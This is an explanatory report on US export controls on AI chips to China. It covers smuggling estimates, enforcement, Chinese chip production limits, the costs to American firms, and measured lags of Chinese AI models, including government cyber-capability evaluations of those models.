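On November 8, Nvidia opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). The New York Times had reported that US authorities considered her a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned within days. Patel and colleagues believe that the resignation was directly tied to chip smuggling, but that is their inference. In Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate, he denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

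Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, less than two weeks after he resigned. Hours later, the Commerce Department announced it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The department also added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

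BIS will presume that it should refuse any license to supply the seven companies. The government cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is a much lower standard than prosecutors would have to meet in a criminal trial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the government did not state that any diversion had occurred.

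### How many chips have been diverted?

Estimates range from a few hundred chips to about a million, partly because researchers count different things. Kondi counted only chips named in public documents. The 56 chips in university contracts were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, would have contained roughly 440 chips. She says her findings almost certainly understate the total. Smugglers have reason to keep their goods out of such records, so her count is best read as proof that diversion happens.

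The Information reported a larger estimate, citing two people who know Alice Huang. They said she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. This works out at about $31,000 per chip, so the two figures are at least consistent. It is unclear how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's purchases. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a podcast interview with The Information's Asia bureau chief, points to other intermediaries in its discussion of the $7.5 billion.

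The highest estimate, from Patel and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power ended up in China. This excludes models such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the estimate to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. But an H100 and its share of the server draw up to about 1.3 kilowatts, and a chip in one of Nvidia's large Blackwell racks draws about 1.7, so 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 900,000 to 1.2 million chips.

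SemiAnalysis makes its estimate by subtracting the chips that data centers outside China report having from the chips that leave factories. This method can detect smuggling that leaves no documents, but small errors in the totals become large errors in the difference. Suppose factories shipped 20 gigawatts of chips and analysts located 18.5 gigawatts outside China, leaving 1.5 missing. If each total could be wrong by 3%, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.7 gigawatts. Chips in transit or in warehouses would also look missing, as Megaspeed's may have been.

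*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, provides some supporting evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. This gap does not by itself show illegal sales, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears only in China's figures for trade with Taiwan, even if the sale is legal. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which need no license.

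The prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers and about as much as a server with eight recent AI chips. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. The estimated 1.5 gigawatts of chips would cost roughly $30 billion to $40 billion at Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 per chip, so the public data for 2026 would account for about a quarter to a third of the estimate. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and private data that outsiders can't check.

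| Source | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kondi | Chinese procurement records, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips |
| Kondi | Southeast Asian trade records, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million |
| Nvidia's Megaspeed audit, reported by Grunewald | Inspections of data centers and warehouses | 50,000 chips missing at first; Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all |
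| The Information, reported by Grunewald | Two people who know Alice Huang | About 240,000 chips |
| Patel and colleagues | Chips produced compared with chips located outside China | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 million chips |

It seems very likely that smugglers have moved tens of thousands of chips, since the criminal cases involve billions of dollars' worth of servers. A total near a million is plausible, but that estimate relies mostly on one company's data. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of diversion (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*), but he told the Senate on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

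### Can the United States enforce its rules?

The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, alleging that they smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips. But investigations are slow compared with the chip market. The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed about two years after it began investigating and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The listing makes it harder for Megaspeed to buy equipment from other suppliers, but it doesn't recover chips already sold.

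License requirements can work faster, because a seller must wait for permission. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues also cite reports that banks suspended loans for related projects and that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. These reactions came within about two weeks, but they also affect customers with no connection to China.

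Someone still has to check where chips go after they are sold. Kondi recommends post-sale inspections and closer cooperation between BIS and governments in the region. Nvidia has developed tracking technology called Fleet Intelligence and created two senior compliance posts, though Huang told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone. Because Nvidia profits from sales even when the chips are later diverted, its own audits are a poor substitute for independent ones.

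### What would stricter enforcement achieve?

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares two policies by their effect on the "compute gap". The research firm defines this as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad. A gap of 5x means that Chinese companies have one unit of compute for every five in the United States.

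Under the transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it restricts renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The results also depend on how many AI chips China can make itself.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output stays weak | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows strongly |
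|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

For every 100 units of computing power in the United States in 2027, Chinese companies would have about 14 under the transactional policy and 8 under strict enforcement. If the US total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would leave them with about 42% less compute than the transactional policy. That is close to Grunewald's estimate for smuggled and rented chips, although Rhodium's figure also reflects the loss of the H200. Chinese compute could still grow in absolute terms while the gap widens, if the US total grows faster.

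Chinese chip production matters more in 2030 than in 2027. If output is weak, Chinese companies would have 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 under the transactional policy as under strict enforcement. If output is strong, they would have only about 1.7 times as much, because domestic chips would replace much of the compute lost to the controls.

Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would push China to make more chips. If they are right, strict enforcement would come with strong Chinese output and the transactional policy with weak output, and both would lead to a gap of 5x in 2030. Enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, but China would end the period with a strong chip industry and much less need for American suppliers. If Chinese output doesn't depend on US policy, strict enforcement produces the larger gap in every case.

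Both scenarios assume that Washington can stop smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has not yet managed to do. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls. Beijing would meanwhile keep trying to replace American chips.

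## What have the controls done to the chip industries of China and the United States?

US controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but they also deny those chipmakers the machines and memory they need to serve those customers well. As a result, Huawei leads its home market with a chip about half as powerful as one that Nvidia released in 2022. American suppliers have lost sales, though the AI boom has more than made up for those Nvidia lost.

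### How far behind are Chinese AI chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which accounts for about 80% of the AI compute China produces, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider because Huawei's chips are slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half the H100's. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute.

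Huawei compares better with Nvidia when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version of Huawei's 950 with the fastest memory, costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can generate text, so Chinese chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chen Jing, a Chinese technology researcher, as saying that chips from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon can already handle many of the tasks involved in running models.

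Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. It sells a system that links 384 chips and planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard system links 72. In a system that large, data often has to cross several shared links, so a job runs well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

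At an event in September 2026, Huawei moved up the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). The company also admitted there that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). An earlier launch doesn't help much if Huawei can't get enough parts to build the chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

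### What limits Chinese production?

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, before the US restrictions on it took effect, and Huawei has been using up its share. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei still depends on foreign memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese companies can supply | 750,000 |
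| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips need foreign memory, and half use a slower kind. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. But the stockpile will probably run out this year, and Huawei will then depend on smugglers and Chinese suppliers, mainly the memory maker CXMT. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028.

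CXMT was starting about 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month at the end of 2025, and analysts expect it to start 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total compute in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

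Processors are a less urgent problem. According to an estimate that SemiAnalysis called conservative, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could start about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Making the Huawei AI chips in SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast would take at most 20,000 a month. But many of the processors on SMIC's wafers don't work, and Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC does with similar technology. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's production takes about eight months from bare wafer to packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

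Defects are especially costly for AI chips because the pieces of silicon, called dies, are large. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, the share of good dies falls exponentially with their area:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimeters work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would. This effect of die size also helps explain why Huawei switched to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 square millimeters. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, that would raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%.

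SMIC also lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest patterns, so it has to print those patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

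Huawei therefore plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another. This year's phone chip has a partial second layer, which Huawei says raised its transistor density by 54%. Huawei's first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Nvidia plans to do something similar in 2028, with much denser layers. US controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Chinese companies appear to be investing in technology for which they can still buy the equipment.

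### Have the controls made China more self-reliant?

Chinese companies buy fewer American chips than they used to. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He has since said that it had "dropped to zero," although Nvidia later sold some H200s there. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He relied on Huawei's own data, which presumably leave out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

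Chinese chipmakers can gain a larger share of their home market without having better technology. In 2020, Huawei released a phone processor that TSMC made with a 5-nanometer process. US rules then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and six years later SMIC's best process in mass production is still in the 7-nanometer class. The controls gave SMIC a major customer, which probably helped it improve, but they made Huawei's chips worse than they would be if TSMC still made them.

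China's drive for self-reliance also started well before the controls. The government set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan the next year. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, one of the plan's targets was to have Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines before 2030. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The controls may explain part of the most recent increase, but spending was already rising before October 2022.

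The controls added demand for Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers already had money and government targets, but their customers could buy better products from abroad. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a more unified and urgent push since the controls began, and it seems plausible that private companies joined in only once they could no longer count on foreign suppliers. Huawei, for example, has been removing American hardware and software from its personal computers, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The controls' effect on the memory chipmaker CXMT is less clear. China's share of the world memory market grew from almost nothing to 5% in five years, but CXMT was founded in 2016 and would have had Beijing's support without the controls.

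Lithography is a useful test, because the United States and its allies have restricted it most tightly and Beijing had already set a target date for it. If Epoch AI is right that China won't have its own advanced machines until after 2030, China will miss that target despite the extra urgency, though the target may have been unrealistic from the start. Pressure alone has evidently not been enough to solve lithography, the hardest problem.

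The controls have probably sped up the replacement of American products while slowing the growth of China's total compute. Which effect matters more depends on when the decisive advances in AI come. ICLE, an American think tank, cites skeptics who argue that if those advances are ten or more years away, China will have time to build its own industry and American companies will have lost revenue for little benefit. If they come within a few years, a memory shortage in China in 2027 could matter more than a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2036.

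### Why did Beijing turn down chips it could buy?

The 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will produce in 2026. Chinese technology companies wanted them, but the Chinese government was reluctant to rely more on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

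Beijing has good reason to think the supply of American chips is unreliable, as the halt to H20 sales in 2025 showed. The Chinese business outlet Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the H20 license requirement as important leverage in the two countries' tariff dispute. A Chinese company that builds a data center around American chips could be unable to expand it the next time the two governments disagree.

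American officials have also said openly that they want China to stay dependent. When H20 sales resumed in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. Security may be a real concern, but it also gives China a convenient reason to favor domestic suppliers. In 2023 the same regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory from the American company Micron.

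China's import limits also protect Huawei's home market. US controls did the same between 2022 and 2025 by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China. When Washington relaxed those controls, Beijing imposed its own limits. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes the protected home market as one of China's structural advantages, because steady demand lets manufacturers cut costs and pay for research.

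Huang and others argue that selling chips to China will keep it dependent on American technology, but sales can't do that if Beijing refuses to let the chips in. Huang's supporters could reply that Beijing might have been more willing to buy if the controls had never existed. That may be true, but lifting the controls now would not restore the trust that existed before 2022.

Much of the harm falls on Chinese developers. Ma Jihua, an analyst quoted by Tao, said that companies planning to run their models on H200s would have to change their plans. Beijing has tried to limit the damage by letting in a small number of H200s. It also objected when the United States restricted remote access in November. Renting chips abroad gives Chinese developers compute without filling China's own data centers with American hardware, so it conflicts less with self-reliance than importing the chips does.

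### China's controls on materials

China has also restricted exports of materials whose production it dominates. In August 2023 it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialized chips and optical equipment. It banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States on December 3, 2024, the day after the United States announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory.

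China's controls on rare earths had a greater effect. These metals go into the strong magnets that electric motors, weapons and chipmaking machines need, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to new US tariffs, it began requiring licenses to export seven of them and magnets that contain them. Carmakers outside China soon ran short. In July, the United States lifted recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China and let H20 sales resume. Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the agreement on magnets.

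In October 2025, China announced rules that copied the American foreign direct product rule. They would have required a Chinese license for some goods made entirely abroad that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for advanced chips. After Presidents Trump and Xi met that month, China suspended the rules for a year. The United States in turn suspended a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

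China therefore got some chip controls relaxed. But its restrictions on rare earths encourage others to find new suppliers, just as American chip controls do. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its output. Refining rare earths is dirty and often unprofitable, but it is far easier than building an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, so China's leverage will probably fade sooner than that of the United States and its allies.

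### What have the controls cost American companies?

Nvidia's sales in China more than doubled during the first years of the controls. In the fiscal year ending January 2022, its revenue from China and Hong Kong was $7.1 billion, or 26% of its total. Three years later it was $17.1 billion, but only 13% of the total, because sales elsewhere had grown much faster. Nvidia kept selling to Chinese customers partly by designing chips that fit the rules.

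The losses came when the rules changed suddenly. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government halted H20 sales in April 2025, largely for chips and parts it could not easily sell to anyone else. For the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed H200 sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of the total. If China still supplied 13% of Nvidia's revenue, sales there would have been about $15 billion that quarter.

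That comparison overstates the loss, however. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so the factory capacity and memory that would have gone into chips for China can go into chips for other customers. The loss would be much larger if demand fell and Nvidia needed every buyer.

Smaller suppliers have fewer alternatives. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, studies them by matching US export restrictions on Chinese companies with data on who supplied those companies, then comparing the affected American suppliers with similar firms. After a customer came under the restrictions, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than expected, an average loss of $857 million in market value and a total loss of $130 billion. The suppliers also became less profitable, employed fewer people, and often stopped selling to Chinese customers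 whom the restrictions didn't cover. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

A CSIS study of about thirty companies found that the controls did no harm to innovation. This is consistent with evidence that companies lost customers and market value, because a company can suffer those losses without cutting its research budget. But a sample this small can reliably reveal only large effects, and the AI boom gave many chip companies reasons to spend more on research regardless of what happened in China.

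Makers of chipmaking machines even sold more to China for a time. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose from 27% in its 2023 fiscal year to 37% in 2024, as Chinese factories bought equipment for older kinds of chips and stocked up in case the rules tightened. SMIC's total capacity is still growing by about 10% a year. American companies could lose much of their equipment sales to China if the controls broaden or Chinese competitors improve. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models the complete loss of the Chinese market, so its estimates apply to stricter policies than the present controls.

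### Will AI chips go the way of satellites?

Critics of the controls often compare them to US restrictions on satellites. In the 1990s, two American satellite makers helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress feared that this had improved Chinese missiles. From March 1999, the United States applied the same export rules to commercial satellites as to weapons. These rules covered sales to allies as well as rivals, and a foreign satellite could fall under US law if it contained a single controlled American part.

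European companies responded by designing satellites without the American parts. Alcatel Space, now part of Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled US components, and customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets. By industry estimates, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63% in the late 1990s to a little over 40% by the mid-2000s. The controls were only partly responsible, because the telecommunications crash also hurt demand. But Congress eventually accepted that the controls had done damage, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules, though exports to China remained banned.

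The comparison holds in one important respect, which is that a foreign company that fears losing its American supplier has a reason to find another, even a worse one. Huawei's personal computers are an example. The comparison fails for the most advanced AI chips because there is no equivalent of Alcatel. European companies could already make competitive satellites in 1999, whereas Huawei can't even supply China. Removing American parts from an AI chip also isn't enough to escape US law, which covers chips that foreign factories make with American machines. A company would have to replace much of the factory too.

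American AI chips also remain available to most of the world, although new license requirements for Southeast Asia and Brazil make the policy a little more like the one for satellites. Nvidia's sales are growing fast enough that it can keep paying for research without Chinese customers, which satellite makers in a weak market could not do as easily.

The satellite precedent fits chipmaking machines better. Stacking layers of circuits requires etching deep holes through the silicon, and both Lam Research, an American company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one, sell machines for this. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover Lam's machines but not Tokyo Electron's. A Chinese factory that can't buy from Lam can therefore turn to an experienced competitor, much as satellite buyers turned to Alcatel. China is also developing its own suppliers. One of them, Naura, introduced a machine for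 bonding chip layers in March 2026.

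## Have the controls held back Chinese AI models?

On most broad measures, the best Chinese models reach a given level of capability four to eight months after the best American ones. No Chinese model has taken the overall lead since at least 2023. The controls may explain part of this lag, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with all the chips they wanted.

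### How do researchers measure the lag?

Capability lag is the time one group of models takes to reach a level that another group has already reached. Measuring it requires a common scale, since developers report results on different benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and replace them as models improve. Several groups use item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, uses the simplest version:

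chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI converts capability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. It rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with capability.

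Converting scores into a lag in months requires more choices. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), shows this for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 falls between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing trend lines through each country's best models gives 6.1 months. Both figures are based on when American models reached K3's level. If projected forward, the Chinese trend line would take 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April.

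The scores are also imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for K3 ran from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's data, American models passed through that range between December 2025 and April 2026, so K3's lag could have been from about three to seven months.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, but the second figure leaves out closed Chinese models and covers a shorter period, so the two figures don't show that China's lag fell from seven months to four.

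CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro that same month was about eight months. At the other extreme, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed American model's score on a broad index. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after the American model's release.

Governments have paid particular attention to cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

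The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. On ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). CAISI (2026) reported that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the leading US models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 also completed 17 of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

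The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards, so the test compares what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. It also doesn't measure how many months K3 is behind. American models had improved unusually fast at cyberattacks that spring, so K3 could score far below them and still trail them by only a few months.

The next test supports that interpretation. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares K3.1 Pro, released in October, with Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. One extra success in ten attempts means very little, so the two models performed about equally. Neither completed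 the attack on the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

The institute concluded that the lag had broadly held at four to seven months. K3.1 Pro's result may understate Moonshot's abilities, because the company deliberately made the model worse at writing exploits before publishing its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models on a broad index, since 2023 | 7 months behind on average, range 4 to 14 |
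| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on the same index, since January 2026 | 4 months behind on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models in five fields | About 8 months behind |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months behind |
| CAISI and AISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and leading US models on writing exploits | 32.2% against an average of 76.2% |
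| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models on a broad index | 64 days behind when the weights came out |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on simulated networks | Similar to a model released four months earlier |

### Why do the measures disagree?

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models depend most on the choice of benchmark. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some are not public. V4 Pro outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one public set of contest mathematics problems, but trailed it by 44% to 60% on an unpublished programming test. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, intentionally or not, so unpublished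 ones are probably a better guide to general ability.

Kimi K3 was a strong model, but it erased the American lead only in some kinds of work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that K3 had beaten the leading American models at building web pages. But K3 did worse on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, reported that the model's preliminary score on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

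Using the same benchmarks for every period would create a different problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits the models of its own time. Once a test becomes easy, every good model scores close to 100%, and the scores no longer show real differences between models.

The measured lag also depends on the date chosen, because it is always shortest on launch day and grows until the developer releases a better model. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro in its own apps on October 24, when its lag was 53 days, and published the weights on November 4, when the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had reached 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing better.

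A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. The open-weight models in Epoch AI's comparison were eight points behind the best closed models on the ECI. That is a lag of eight months if the closed models gain 12 points a year, but only four months if they gain 24. The lag can therefore shrink even if the capability gap stays the same.

Finally, these comparisons use public release dates, but developers have their models earlier. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. If American developers typically hold models back longer than Chinese developers do, for safety testing for example, the true lag is longer than the published one. Stronger unreleased American models also mean that China has further to go to catch up, though they change the backward-looking lag only if they were the first to reach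 the level being compared.

### How has scarce compute changed Chinese models?

Chinese developers have become very good at training with little compute. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 21 trillion trillion operations to train, according to Epoch AI's estimates. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about 4.2 trillion trillion, a fifth as many, and scored 20 points higher on the ECI. American developers also became more efficient over this period, so scarcity can't be the only reason. But leading Chinese companies barely increased their training compute in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4.0 trillion trillion operations in January of that year, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 trillion trillion a year later. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 66 trillion trillion.

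One design that saves compute, called mixture of experts, uses only some of a model's weights for each token. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion weights but uses 22 billion per token, which cuts the arithmetic by about 90%. The design doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to store every weight.

DeepSeek also trained its V3 model mostly with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers save memory and time, but rounding errors can ruin a long training run, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for the most sensitive steps. It trained V3 on H800s, whose chip-to-chip links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. To make up for the slower links, DeepSeek assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to managing traffic between chips.

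These savings probably help explain why Chinese models are cheap to use. At the developers' listed prices, a long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Opus got much further than V4 Pro, and a developer can set its prices below its costs. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar ability, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark. Training on American models' outputs could also have saved Chinese developers compute. According to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), analysts think that efficiency explains at least some of these developers' progress.

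The chip shortage hasn't kept Chinese models small. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Moonshot then built K3.1 Pro on the same base model by adding much more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that suits the H20 best.

Chip shortages also affect where companies train and run their models. Chinese companies have often found it easier to rent chips abroad for large training runs, while the H20s and Huawei chips they have at home are better suited to running finished models. A company might therefore train in Malaysia and serve its Chinese customers from China. A company with a stockpile of training chips in China might instead train there and serve foreign customers from data centers near those customers. It is unclear how common either arrangement is, and the November 2026 rule on remote access will make both harder.

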